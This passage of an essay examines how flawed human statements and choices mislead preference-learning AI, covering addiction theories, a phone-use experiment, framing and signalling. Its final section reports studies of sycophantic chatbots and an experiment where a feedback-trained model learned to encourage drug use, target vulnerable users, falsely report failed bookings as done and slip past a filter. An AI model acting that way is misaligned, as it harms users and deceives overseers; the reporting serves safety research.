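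The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer the main alternative. In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), they argue that addicts often use a drug when they do not prefer to. In their model, a person in a "cold" mode considers all his options and their consequences. Cues such as a place where he used to take the drug can put him in a "hot" mode, in which he takes it regardless of his preferences. A cue is more likely to trigger the hot mode the more he has used the drug in the past.

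Bernheim and Rangel cite addicts who describe what they are doing as a mistake while they are doing it. This is akrasia in a stricter sense than present bias, because the woman with the film thinks, at eleven at night, that it is worth watching.

*From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) disagrees only partly with Becker and Murphy. It says that people sometimes use addictive substances rationally and sometimes by mistake, in response to a cue. If so, an AI system would have to distinguish the two kinds of purchase, even though both produce the same sales record.

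### What evidence separates the two theories?

Much of the evidence fits both theories. According to Becker and Murphy, an addict who learns that the price will rise next year should cut down now, because a smaller habit will be cheaper to keep up. Studies have found that users do this. In the interview *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), Murphy said that the data are inconsistent with a model in which addicts ignore the future, and that people look "mostly rational". But Bernheim and Rangel accept the same finding, since the addict in their theory plans ahead whenever he is in the cold mode.

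Heroin use among American soldiers in Vietnam is similarly ambiguous. Most of the soldiers who were addicted quit after coming home, and they relapsed much less than other young male addicts. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the soldiers met fewer of the cues they associated with the drug at home. Becker and Murphy suggest that the stress of the war had raised the soldiers' demand for heroin, which fell when the stress ended.

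Figures on quitting don't settle the question either. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. Becker and Murphy expect many failed attempts when people don't know which method will suit them. They could also dismiss the 70% because people can say they want to quit without giving anything up.

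Commitment devices are better evidence. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes them feel very ill if they drink. If an alcoholic's present and future choices followed one consistent plan, he would drink later only when drinking was his best option, and a pill that punished him for drinking would only harm him. Disulfiram does nothing to ease withdrawal, so it is hard to see it as an easier way to quit. Methadone is weaker evidence because it gives heroin users a mild high, and a rational addict might use it to make quitting less painful.

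Bernheim and Rangel also note that a recovering addict with a strong craving is less likely to give in if someone reminds him of consequences he already knows about. This suggests that his attention affects his choice separately from what he knows and wants.

Overall, the evidence favours Bernheim and Rangel's view that some drug use is a mistake by the addict's own standards. It does not show what share of use is a mistake, and a system would need that number to discount an addict's purchases correctly.

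### How much phone use comes from poor self-control?

The best attempt to measure such a number concerns smartphones. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 and recorded their use of web browsers and five apps: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the browsers and apps combined.

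The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants and offered them \$2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. They announced this bonus three weeks in advance. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit they had reached. The researchers encouraged participants to set limits that matched their own ideal use, but did not pay them to do so.

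The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the first three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three, which suggests that app use is partly a habit. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the final weeks, 78% of those with the tool still had limits strict enough to affect them.

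The experiment also tested whether people act like Becker and Murphy's rational addict. Someone who expects a bonus in three weeks for cutting down, and knows that habits persist, should start now to make the later cut easier. The researchers calculated that a fully forward-looking person would have reduced use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began. The measured reduction was about 2 minutes, or 12% of that. Yet the participants had correctly predicted that the effects of the bonus would outlast it, so they knew about the habit but mostly didn't act on that knowledge. Allcott and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with earlier studies that ruled out complete short-sightedness.

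To estimate how much of the use came from self-control problems, they modelled temptation as an extra value, $\gamma$, that people place on each hour in the moment but not in advance. The bonus of \$2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, while the limits cut it by 24 minutes in their first three weeks. A price of about \$1.09 an hour would therefore have cut use by as much as the limits did, so they estimated $\gamma$ at about \$1.09 an hour.

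Habit makes the long-run effect of self-control problems larger, because each extra minute spent now leads to about a third of a minute more per day in the next three weeks. With habit included, *Digital addiction* estimates that without self-control problems people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a reduction of 31%. The same researchers' 2026 policy brief, which has the same title, puts the reduction at about one-third.

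The 48-minute figure is less certain than the 22-minute figure. It depends on a model that predicted the effect of the limits would grow over time, but the effect shrank slightly. The participants were volunteers during a pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits. About half of the time the limits removed went to other apps on the same phone. However, most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger estimates.

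These results are evidence against fully rational addiction, at least for phones. They don't confirm Bernheim and Rangel's account, because the model assumes temptation is constant and the experiment did not vary the cues people encountered.

If the estimate is right, a system that counted all 153 minutes as time people wanted to spend would overstate that time by nearly half. Treating all 153 minutes as addiction would be a worse mistake, since about 105 of them would remain without temptation. In the first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. The loss from the minutes people regret also seems small for each person. The researchers roughly estimate it at 22 cents per person per day, though this would total about \$19 billion a year across 240 million American users.

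### Sellers who profit from other people's flaws

A business can make money from these flaws without understanding them. The health clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied profited from inertia, people's tendency to leave things as they are. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the cancellation. At the standard monthly fees of \$70 to \$85, that member paid between \$160 and \$200 without using the club.

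Unsubsidised members who started on the monthly contract paid the club an average of \$1,423 over their whole membership, \$614 more than the same visits would have cost with ten-visit passes. The monthly contract renewed automatically, while the annual contract expired unless the member signed up again. Annual members also overpaid in their first year, at about \$15 a visit, but over their whole membership they lost nothing on average. Some of this difference arises because keener members chose the annual contract. But they made only about 10% more visits in the early months, so the renewal rule probably accounts for a good part of the \$614.

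Gym members on monthly contracts paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months. A system that treated each renewal as a purchase would infer that the monthly members valued the gym more. If its target were subscription revenue, it would learn to prefer contracts that renew automatically. DellaVigna and Malmendier suggest that inertia may explain why automatic renewal is so common among newspapers, credit cards and mail-order firms, though they don't claim that the gyms designed their contracts to exploit anyone.

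Sellers can also influence what people notice. O'Donoghue and Rabin remark that people give too much weight to rewards that are physically close or stand out, as well as to rewards that come soon. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* models how seemingly irrelevant features of a person's surroundings suddenly change behaviour, and suggests that advertisers could use the model to design campaigns. On phones, the best-known techniques for capturing attention are autoplay and feeds that never end. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have banned both, on the theory that they make social media more addictive. Allcott and colleagues did not test either feature.

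This misleads a system that learns from choices. Suppose a man never wants to smoke when he is in Bernheim and Rangel's cold mode, but on 30 evenings out of 100 he passes a cigarette display that puts him in the hot mode, and he smokes. The Boltzmann model, with its reliability parameter set to 1, gives smoking a utility of $\ln(30/70)$, or about $-0.85$, relative to not smoking. That is a mild dislike, but his actual preference is never to smoke. If the shop moves the display closer to the door and he smokes on 60 evenings out of 100, the estimate rises to $\ln(60/40)$, or about $+0.41$. The system would infer that he has come to like smoking, even though his preferences haven't changed.

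Most records of what people choose come from shops and apps designed to sell more. A system that learns from these records therefore counts the effects of that design as part of a customer's taste. Purchases alone may not be enough to separate the two, and fully testing the model in the paper on cue-triggered behaviour requires information other than choices.

### Options people did not have or did not know about

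People can also choose sensibly and still mislead a system about what they want. A choice shows at most which option a person ranked highest among those he was considering, given what he believed at the time:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in M} \sum_s p(s)\,U(c,s)$$

Here $c^*$ is what he chooses, $M$ is the set of options he considers, $p(s)$ is how likely he thinks state $s$ of the world is, and $U(c,s)$ is how much he would like option $c$ in that state. To learn $U$ from $c^*$, a system also needs $M$ and $p$. If it assumes that he considered every available option and knew the facts, it will attribute choices he made out of ignorance to his preferences.

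For example, a man drives 50 minutes to work because he thinks the train takes 70, but it now takes 40. A system that assumes he knows the current timetable will infer that he is willing to give up ten minutes each way to drive. It might then look for a more comfortable car for him, when he may hate driving and only need the timetable.

Bernheim and Rangel also point out that a person may fail to choose the option he would most prefer because he doesn't think of it. If the smoker has never heard of nicotine patches, his choices between cigarette brands can't show whether he would like patches, however many years of purchases are recorded.

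These errors differ from present bias. The woman with the film already knew she would be tired, so telling her again might achieve little, whereas the driver would change his mind as soon as he saw the timetable. Other people know what they are missing but can't get it. Someone who buys tinned vegetables because the only shop within reach has no fresh ones doesn't need information, and a system that filled her cupboard with tins would mistake a limit on her choices for a preference.

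The phone experiment shows how far this can mislead. Only about 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them from the rest of the study. A system that looked at what everyone else had installed would have inferred that they didn't want limits. Yet most of those who received the new tool set limits and kept them, and they were willing to give up an average of \$4.20 to have it for three more weeks. Allcott and colleagues don't know why so few people had used such an app before. They suggest that existing apps may be too expensive or too easy to evade, or that people may not know about them. They also accept that their volunteers may have been unusually keen.

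## Are the two lists of flaws really separate?

The two lists overlap. Framing and signalling are usually thought to distort what people say, but framing also changes real financial decisions, and people also signal with what they buy. Weakness of will is usually thought to distort what people choose, but hunger or anger can also change what they say they want. So a developer who knows only whether an AI system learned from statements or from choices can't be sure which flaws to expect.

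### Framing in surveys and pension plans

The best-known framing effect comes from a survey question, the "Asian disease problem". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease outbreak and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One would save a fixed number of people for certain. The other was a gamble that could save everyone or no one, with the same number of survivors on average. Most people chose the certain programme when the results were described as lives saved, but most chose the gamble when the same results were described as deaths.

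If 90 people are at risk, "30 will be saved" and "60 will die" mean the same thing. A system that learned from answers to the first wording would conclude that people don't want to gamble with lives, while one that learned from the second would conclude that they do.

Nobody who answered was running a health programme, but evidence from pension plans suggests that the effect persists when the stakes are real. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that changed what happened to new employees who did nothing. When employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Employees had the same options under both rules, and three of the companies added a large contribution of their own for those who joined.

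A system that used enrolment to infer how much people want to save would reach nearly opposite conclusions about the two groups. It would be wrong about at least one group, unless the companies started hiring people who were much keener to save when they changed the rule.

A default is more than a description, because leaving it takes some effort. People may plan to switch but keep putting it off, or they may read the default as advice from someone who has thought about it. Beshears and colleagues give an example of such delay at one company, where two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none of them did. When another firm required new employees to decide within 30 days, the enrolment rate was between the rates under the two default rules, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment.

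### When choosing and pricing disagree

People's choices can also contradict each other when only the way they express them changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people picked the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, playing for their own money, did the same. A common explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price.

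Suppose bet A has an 80% chance of paying \$10 and bet B has a 10% chance of paying \$80, so each pays \$8 on average. A woman prefers A to B, but says that A is worth \$7 to her and B is worth \$12. A trading system that acted on both her preference and her valuations could sell her B for \$12, let her swap it for A, and buy A back for \$7. She would have agreed to every step and lost \$5.

Even when she has to trade real money at the prices she names, her prices and her picks still rank the bets differently. Both are then choices with consequences, so a rule that choices count for more than words doesn't settle which ranking to use.

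### Spending to impress

The economist Thorstein Veblen used the term "conspicuous consumption" for spending that displays wealth. A man who buys an expensive watch may care less about the watch than about who sees it. Having to spend real money discourages people from exaggerating in surveys, but the watch impresses people because it was expensive, and just claiming to be rich would be much less convincing.

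Everyday behaviour that takes little money or effort can have the same purpose. In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Hanson says that conversation is more plausibly about showing off, though people like to think of it as a way to exchange information. Beshears and colleagues similarly point out that signalling drives some of what people do, although economists often dismiss what people say because it may be signalling.

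A shopping assistant that took the watch at face value would conclude that its owner loves fine watches. It would spend his money on things other people can see, and might never suggest a better mattress. If it served a whole office where everyone wanted to own the best watch, it could also waste money by buying each of them a more expensive one without improving anyone's position.

### Answers given while hungry, angry or aroused

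Impulses can affect what people say they want as well as what they choose. The economist George Loewenstein distinguishes "hot" states, such as hunger, anger, craving or sexual arousal, from "cold" ones, and argues that people in one state misjudge what they would want in the other. He and Dan Ariely asked male students how they would behave in hypothetical sexual situations. When aroused, the students said they were more willing to take risks and to act in morally questionable ways than they did when calm.

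The calm answers may poorly predict what these students would do when aroused, and the aroused answers may predict it better. But that doesn't make the aroused answers a better target for an AI system, because a man can correctly predict that he will take a risk he would rather not take.

Hunger and anger can change what a person wants at the time, so a hungry person may sincerely ask for something he will not want after lunch. In Bernheim and Rangel's theory of addiction, by contrast, the hot mode overrides a person's preferences rather than changing them. According to a blog outline, *Lowenstein 2019 Responds to Duckworth* (2020), Loewenstein sees self-control as a conflict between emotion and more considered thought rather than between the present and the future. That would explain misers and workaholics, who enjoy themselves too little.

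The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, illustrates how mood can change a decision. He gives each desire an invented strength and assumes that the strongest one wins. With the help of medication, a support group and a \$20,000 forfeit, a drinker's wish to stay sober has a strength of 190 and his urge to drink 180, so he stays sober. After a friend dies, anger and grief raise the urge to 200, and leaving the support group lowers the wish to 170, so he drinks. If asked that evening what he wanted, he would probably give a different answer than he would have a week earlier.

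Statements often look calmer than choices because researchers usually collect them at calm moments. Beshears and colleagues point out that you can ask a diner how many courses she plans to eat four hours before she reaches the restaurant, but it is hard to observe her choice until she is there. But you can also ask her while she is looking at the desserts. An AI assistant gets requests at all hours, including the smoker's message at ten at night.

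### Four conditions that may matter more

These cases suggest that a developer should look at the conditions under which people spoke or chose. Four seem to matter most:

- Is the thing available immediately, or is it still distant?
- Does the answer or choice cost the person anything?
- Is anyone watching?
- Does the person respond automatically or think it through?

The usual division often works because these conditions tend to go together with the type of signal. Survey answers usually concern something distant, cost nothing and are given to an interviewer. Purchases cost money and often bring pleasure soon. When the conditions change but the type of signal stays the same, the flaws seem to change too. For example, people exaggerated their churchgoing less when they answered without an interviewer, although their answers were still only statements. The woman who would refuse the late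 film a day in advance would presumably say yes if someone asked her at eleven at night.

| Flaw | In what people say | In what people choose | Condition that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing and default effects | Different answers when a question mentions lives saved or deaths | Far more employees in a pension plan when enrolment is automatic | Automatic |
| Preference reversal | A higher price for the riskier bet | Picking the safer bet | Automatic, because the form of the question directs attention |
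| Signalling | Exaggerated churchgoing | An expensive watch | Observed |
| Present bias and hot states | Riskier answers when aroused | A late film on a work night | Immediate |
| Hypothetical bias | Overstated payments to protect a wetland | Less common, though signing up for something free may be an example | Costless |
| Mistaken beliefs | Rating an employer's shares as safer than a diversified fund | Putting retirement savings into those shares | None of the four |

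The conditions can also work against each other. People are less likely to exaggerate in a survey when their answers cost them something, but a high price makes a purchase more impressive to onlookers. An expensive choice made in public can therefore be a worse guide to what someone wants than a private answer that costs nothing.

The case for these four conditions combines separate experiments, none of which varied all four along with the type of signal. The list is also incomplete. Beshears and colleagues give five warning signs that a choice is a poor guide to someone's interests. Two, passive choice and choices between present and future, fit the conditions above. The other three, complexity, limited personal experience and marketing, are not on the list.

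Complexity can discourage people from choosing at all. For every ten investment funds an employer added to its retirement plan, participation fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. At two other firms, offering employees a single preselected option raised participation by 10 to 22 points, although the other options were still available.

Experience matters because people learn from feedback. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. A system that learned only from new customers would infer that they don't mind paying late fees. People get hardly any such feedback on retirement saving, because nobody finds out at forty whether they have saved enough.

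Marketing can make people pay more for the same thing. Some funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in customer service don't explain the gap. But marketing doesn't always lead people into mistakes. People who prefer Pepsi in a blind taste test may enjoy Coke more when they drink it from a Coke bottle, and then they have good reason to buy it.

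These three problems affect statements too. An employee who doesn't understand the funds can't reliably say which one she wants, even when asked in a calm, private setting.

### Weak will or posturing?

Even if we know the conditions, we may not be able to tell what someone wants when his words and choices conflict. If the smoker says he wants to quit but keeps smoking, he may mean it and lack the willpower, or he may prefer to smoke and say he wants to quit because it sounds better. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) argues that everything we call hypocrisy is either deceiving others about how sincere our beliefs are or lacking the will to act on beliefs we sincerely hold.

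In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that posturing explains most of what alcoholics say about wanting to change. He separates what a person can do from what he wants. Influenza reduces how far a person can walk, but Caplan sees alcoholism as an unusually strong taste for alcohol, for which some people will give up a career or a family. Few alcoholics admit this, because regret and a promise to change protect them from blame and punishment. In a 2014 post on Econlib, he imagines a man who has lost his wife and children through drinking. People pity the man if he calls himself a fool and are horrified if he says he prefers whiskey to his family, though he can keep drinking in either case.

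Hanson takes a similar view of more ordinary behaviour. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he argues that people claim high motives when lower ones explain their actions better. For example, they say they chose a profession to help others, when they wanted prestige or income. Someone who notices this about himself can try harder to live up to his ideals, or admit that he cares about them less than he thought. Hanson advises admitting it, because he thinks most people who try harder only deceive themselves more thoroughly.

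The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he had still chosen his ideals, even if other parts of his mind opposed them, and that his task was now to enforce that choice. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Self-deception*, also points out that treating people's impulses, rather than their moral reasoning, as their "real selves" is itself a controversial moral step.

Alexander defends the weak-will reading by dividing preferences into goals, which a person is glad to have, and urges, which he would rather not have. He imagines a machine that gives Caplan an urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan could resist in theory, but the urge is so strong that he never does, and he loses his job and his friends because of it. He doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable. If we said only that he prefers to slap himself, we would miss that he has good reason to destroy the machine.

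Caplan and Alexander are closer on some cases than this suggests. Caplan accepts that inner conflict might describe a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but thinks it doesn't describe a hard-core addict who only wants to be left alone. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander replies that this concedes nearly everything, since most people with an addiction or a mental disorder want to be rid of it or at least ease the worst of it. He accepts that some heavy drinkers don't want to stop, but suspects that many of them would if they had a healthier way to cope with their problems.

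### The commitment test

Caplan's test is whether people will pay to restrict themselves. The website stickK lets users promise to forfeit money if they break a resolution. A smoker, for example, could agree to lose money if a weekly cheek swab showed nicotine. Caplan expects most people to complain that the swab is intrusive, and asks how much they can really care about quitting if they won't put up with it. In 2014, stickK claimed credit for about 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. About 340 pack-a-day smokers would smoke that many in a year, which supports Caplan's view that demand was tiny.

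However, low demand is weak evidence that people are posturing. Someone who wrongly expects to resist temptation tomorrow sees no reason to pay for help, and someone with a weak will may lack the will to sign up. Alexander makes this last objection in a footnote to *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, an earlier post written under the name Yvain. He sees no reason why the balance between the conflicting parts of the mind should change when someone decides whether to use stickK.

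Readers of Caplan's post offered other explanations. The founder of Beeminder, a rival service, thought stickK was doing it wrong. Another reader pointed to Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members weigh themselves in front of each other at least once a month. People may also be unaware of what is available, as Allcott and colleagues suggested about time-limit apps.

High demand would not prove weak will either. A man who tells all his friends about his stickK contract may be signalling, or he may be wrong about needing it. In *Bias on Self-Control Bias*, Hanson asks whether some people overestimate their self-control problems, and says he could find no economics papers that considered this. He later added a 2011 theoretical paper, which found that people who fail to learn how much self-control they have end up underestimating it. Many gym members seem to make the opposite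 mistake and overestimate how often they will go.

### The incentive test

Caplan also proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a threat or reward is enough to change someone's behaviour, he could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. A gun can't make a paralysed man walk, but it could stop an alcoholic from drinking. Milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites studies in which hard drug use was quite sensitive to price, and others in which a high percentage of heavy alcohol and drug users stopped abruptly for a moderate payment.

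Alexander objects that many physical illnesses also fail this test. When he had shingles, which causes severe itching, he could have stopped scratching if someone had held a gun to his head. He also describes a woman who gets a migraine just before her child's wedding. Her wish to attend has a strength of 100, but her urge to stay in a dark room has a strength of 200, so she misses the wedding and is miserable. If someone threatened to shoot her, her fear of death, with a strength of 9,999, would get her there, so by Caplan's test she preferred to stay in her room.

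In Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that physical illness reduces both what people want to do and what they can do. When he is ill, for example, he can't lift as much weight. Alexander replies that people mind the flu because they feel too ill to work or to do the things they enjoy, not because they can't lift as much.

The evidence on payments may even count against Caplan. If a heavy drinker will stop for a moderate sum of money but not to save his marriage, it is hard to believe that he simply values drink above nearly everything else. He may doubt that drinking will end his marriage, while the money is certain, or the money may work because it comes sooner. Either way, the test can show that someone is able to stop, but a person with a weak will usually is, so the test cannot distinguish weak will from a sincere taste for drink.

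### The regret test

If the choice was weak-willed, we would expect the person to regret it later. Caplan considers professed regret part of the pose, so we have to look for regret that people keep private or make sacrifices for. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander describes an alcoholic who goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one very bad day, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. He survives and goes back to his meetings. It would be strange to put on a three-year performance to cover up one night of drinking. Alexander adds that anyone suspicious enough to believe this could explain away any evidence, even dismissing Caplan's hundreds of libertarian essays as cover for a secret Republican.

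This seems to settle the question for the man in the example, but most regret requires much less of people. Regret also tends to come at a misleading time. Suppose a better film is worth 12 to the woman with present bias, while the tiredness it causes is still worth $-10$. A day in advance, with $\beta = 0.5$, she values the evening at $0.5 \times (12 - 10) = +1$, so she plans to watch it. The next morning the pleasure is over and only the $-10$ remains. She may well say she regrets it, although it was worth watching by the standard she applied in advance. A system that believed her morning complaints would cancel films that were good for her.

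People also find some regrets easier to express than others. The lecture slides *Procrastination Talk* (2014) list plans that people seldom voice, such as watching more television or smoking more cigarettes next year. The slides treat this as a sign that people mostly err in favour of the present. But Caplan would also expect people not to voice these plans, because nobody admires them. The slides mention one possible exception, the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose last words were supposedly that he wished he had drunk more champagne.

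A judgement made calmly or with regret is not automatically right either. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* reports Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's view that the preferences paternalists regard as "true" are often just as questionable as the ones they want to correct. For example, a workaholic who regrets every holiday may be wrong to regret them.

### When the two readings agree on the facts

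In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Alexander argues that the two readings describe the same mind, in which the conscious part determines what the drinker says and the unconscious part determines what he does. The readings differ only in which part's preference counts as his real one. Alexander sides with the conscious part because it can reason and make moral judgements. He thinks economists side with choices because choices drive the economy.

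He seems right about a drinker who sincerely believes he wants to stop, but not about one who is lying. Someone who talks of quitting only to please his wife has no reason to try when she is away. Alexander says he has used techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which suggests he was not posturing, though he admits he could be lying about that too. Private effort can therefore help a system identify a liar, but not decide whether to side with a sincere wish or with the stronger urge that defeats it, because both are real.

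People may not have a single real preference. The University of Pennsylvania's *Hypocrisy* applies Kurzban's idea of a divided mind to hypocrisy and concludes that no unified self is behind both words and actions. On this view, developers have to decide how much weight to give stated and revealed preferences, rather than ask which are the real ones.

Some apparent conflicts between what people say and what they do aren't real. Alexander's example is a rich environmentalist who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but drives a gas-guzzling SUV and is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. An assistant that assumed she was weak-willed might try to sell her car, and one that assumed she was posturing might cancel her memberships of environmental groups. Both would be wrong if she wants a tax that everyone has to pay but sees little point in giving up her car alone, because those views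 are consistent.

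## What does an AI pick up when it is trained on what people say and approve?

When a drinker says one thing and does another, an AI system can at least detect the conflict. A chatbot trained on approval ratings gets only a rating of each answer, often from someone who has just read it. Developers like these ratings partly because they are cheap. Users give a thumbs-up for free, while annotators have to be paid, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Many developers now also train on synthetic data based on written principles. But human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*.

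### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose a rater's approval of an answer equals its merit plus its flattery. A woman shows a chatbot her business plan. A frank answer points out that she forgot to budget for rent, and has merit 3 and flattery 0. A flattering answer calls the plan brilliant and suggests a catchier name, and has merit 1 and flattery 3. She gives the frank answer 3 points and the flattering one 4. A system trained to maximise her approval will produce the flattering answer, although she never asked for flattery and would probably deny that it affected her score.

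The developer could add a second measure that tracks merit alone, such as an expert's check. If approval gets a weight of $a$ and the expert's check gets the rest, an answer with merit $m$ and flattery $f$ scores

$$(1-a)\,m + a\,(m+f) = m + af$$

The frank answer still scores 3 and the flattering one now scores $1 + 3a$, so the frank answer scores higher as long as $a$ is below two-thirds. But that threshold drops if training finds a more flattering answer. An answer with merit 1 and flattery 10 beats the frank one whenever $a$ is above one-fifth. A weight that was safe for a weak system can therefore be unsafe for one that is better at finding what people like.

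The flattery term could come from two human flaws. The woman may sincerely think the flattering answer is better because it fits the way she likes to see herself, which is a form of self-deception. Or she may know that the frank answer is more useful but press the thumbs-up because praise feels good in the moment. She gives the same rating in both cases. If she rated on impulse, asking her again a week later might correct the rating, but if she believes the praise, she will probably give the same rating again.

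### Do people really rate flattery more highly?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum's readers had decided that the person was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it.

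After the live chats, people whose chatbot had endorsed them rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than other participants did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

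Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it, which matters for chatbots trained on whether users return. In the live chats, the endorsing replies scored about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale. This preference is modest, but a system that maximises ratings would choose the endorsing reply every time.

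Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests self-flattery more than impulse, because people who call an adviser fair don't seem to think they have chosen comfort over good advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of the reply but did not make it less persuasive.

The experiments are weak evidence about ratings in two ways. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between them. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that readers often took neutral replies as agreement. It is also unclear how many people in the live chats were misled, because no outsider had judged their conflicts and some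 of the people may have been right.

The same researchers tested 11 chatbots, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, crowdsourced human answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The chatbots' average was 48% higher, and the researchers seem to mean percentage points. The chatbots were also tested on 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and they sided with the poster 51% of the time.

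These rates count only answers with a clear verdict, which the typical chatbot gave on fewer than 900 of the about 3,000 general questions. The comparison also can't show that approval ratings caused the difference. The human answers came from strangers online, who may be blunter than friends, and language models are trained on plenty of writing by both.

### Training a model on flawed feedback

To test what training on approval does, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and compared the result with the original. Other AI models played the users and rated the model's answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

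They did so in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of answers that supported them. The model learned to encourage them. One user was a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose, but was nervous about a restaurant critic's visit. The model told him that a small hit was a great idea.
- **Politics.** Users asked about political questions in a way that gave away their own opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.
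- **Advice on actions.** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful. If they did it, they enjoyed it at first and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that prevents rejection was unlikely to matter much.
- **Bookings.** Users asked for a table or a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

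Users in the political conversations show self-flattery, since they approve of hearing that they are right. The chef and the transplant patient are closer to impulse, since both know the risk but reward an answer that makes the next few hours easier. The bookings involve neither flaw, because even a patient and honest user would have given a thumbs-up and found out the truth only on reaching the restaurant.

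The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well almost everywhere and nobody had instructed it to manipulate anyone. In one of the researchers' examples, a man who has been trying to quit smoking asks whether he should smoke. The model strongly advises against it before training, but afterwards, if he seems easy to manipulate, it tells him to go ahead because he can always quit later.

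Since not all real users would reward harmful encouragement, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to treat the other 98% properly and to give harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable 2%. It could identify the vulnerable users from notes about each user's history and character. For example, a chef named Mateo writes that his temper is ruining his marriage and driving away his staff. When the notes portray him as independent, the model praises him for facing the problem and offers to help him find its causes, but when they portray him as gullible, it blames his wife and staff.

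Such a small group can matter because a model can score higher by treating its members differently. Suppose sensible users give frank advice 1 point and harmful encouragement 0, while the vulnerable 2% do the reverse. A model that gives everyone frank advice earns an average of 0.98, but one that switches to encouragement for the vulnerable users earns 1.00. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the training target counts against it. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would see a model that gives good advice 98% of the time.

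As a first safeguard, the researchers mixed standard safety-training examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before they were used for training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of claiming false successes. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model suggested that the subtitles might be tiring and that the user could try a trailer first. The filter was much worse at catching this kind of answer.

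Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the therapy conversations less harmful, so the scores could have falsely reassured a developer.

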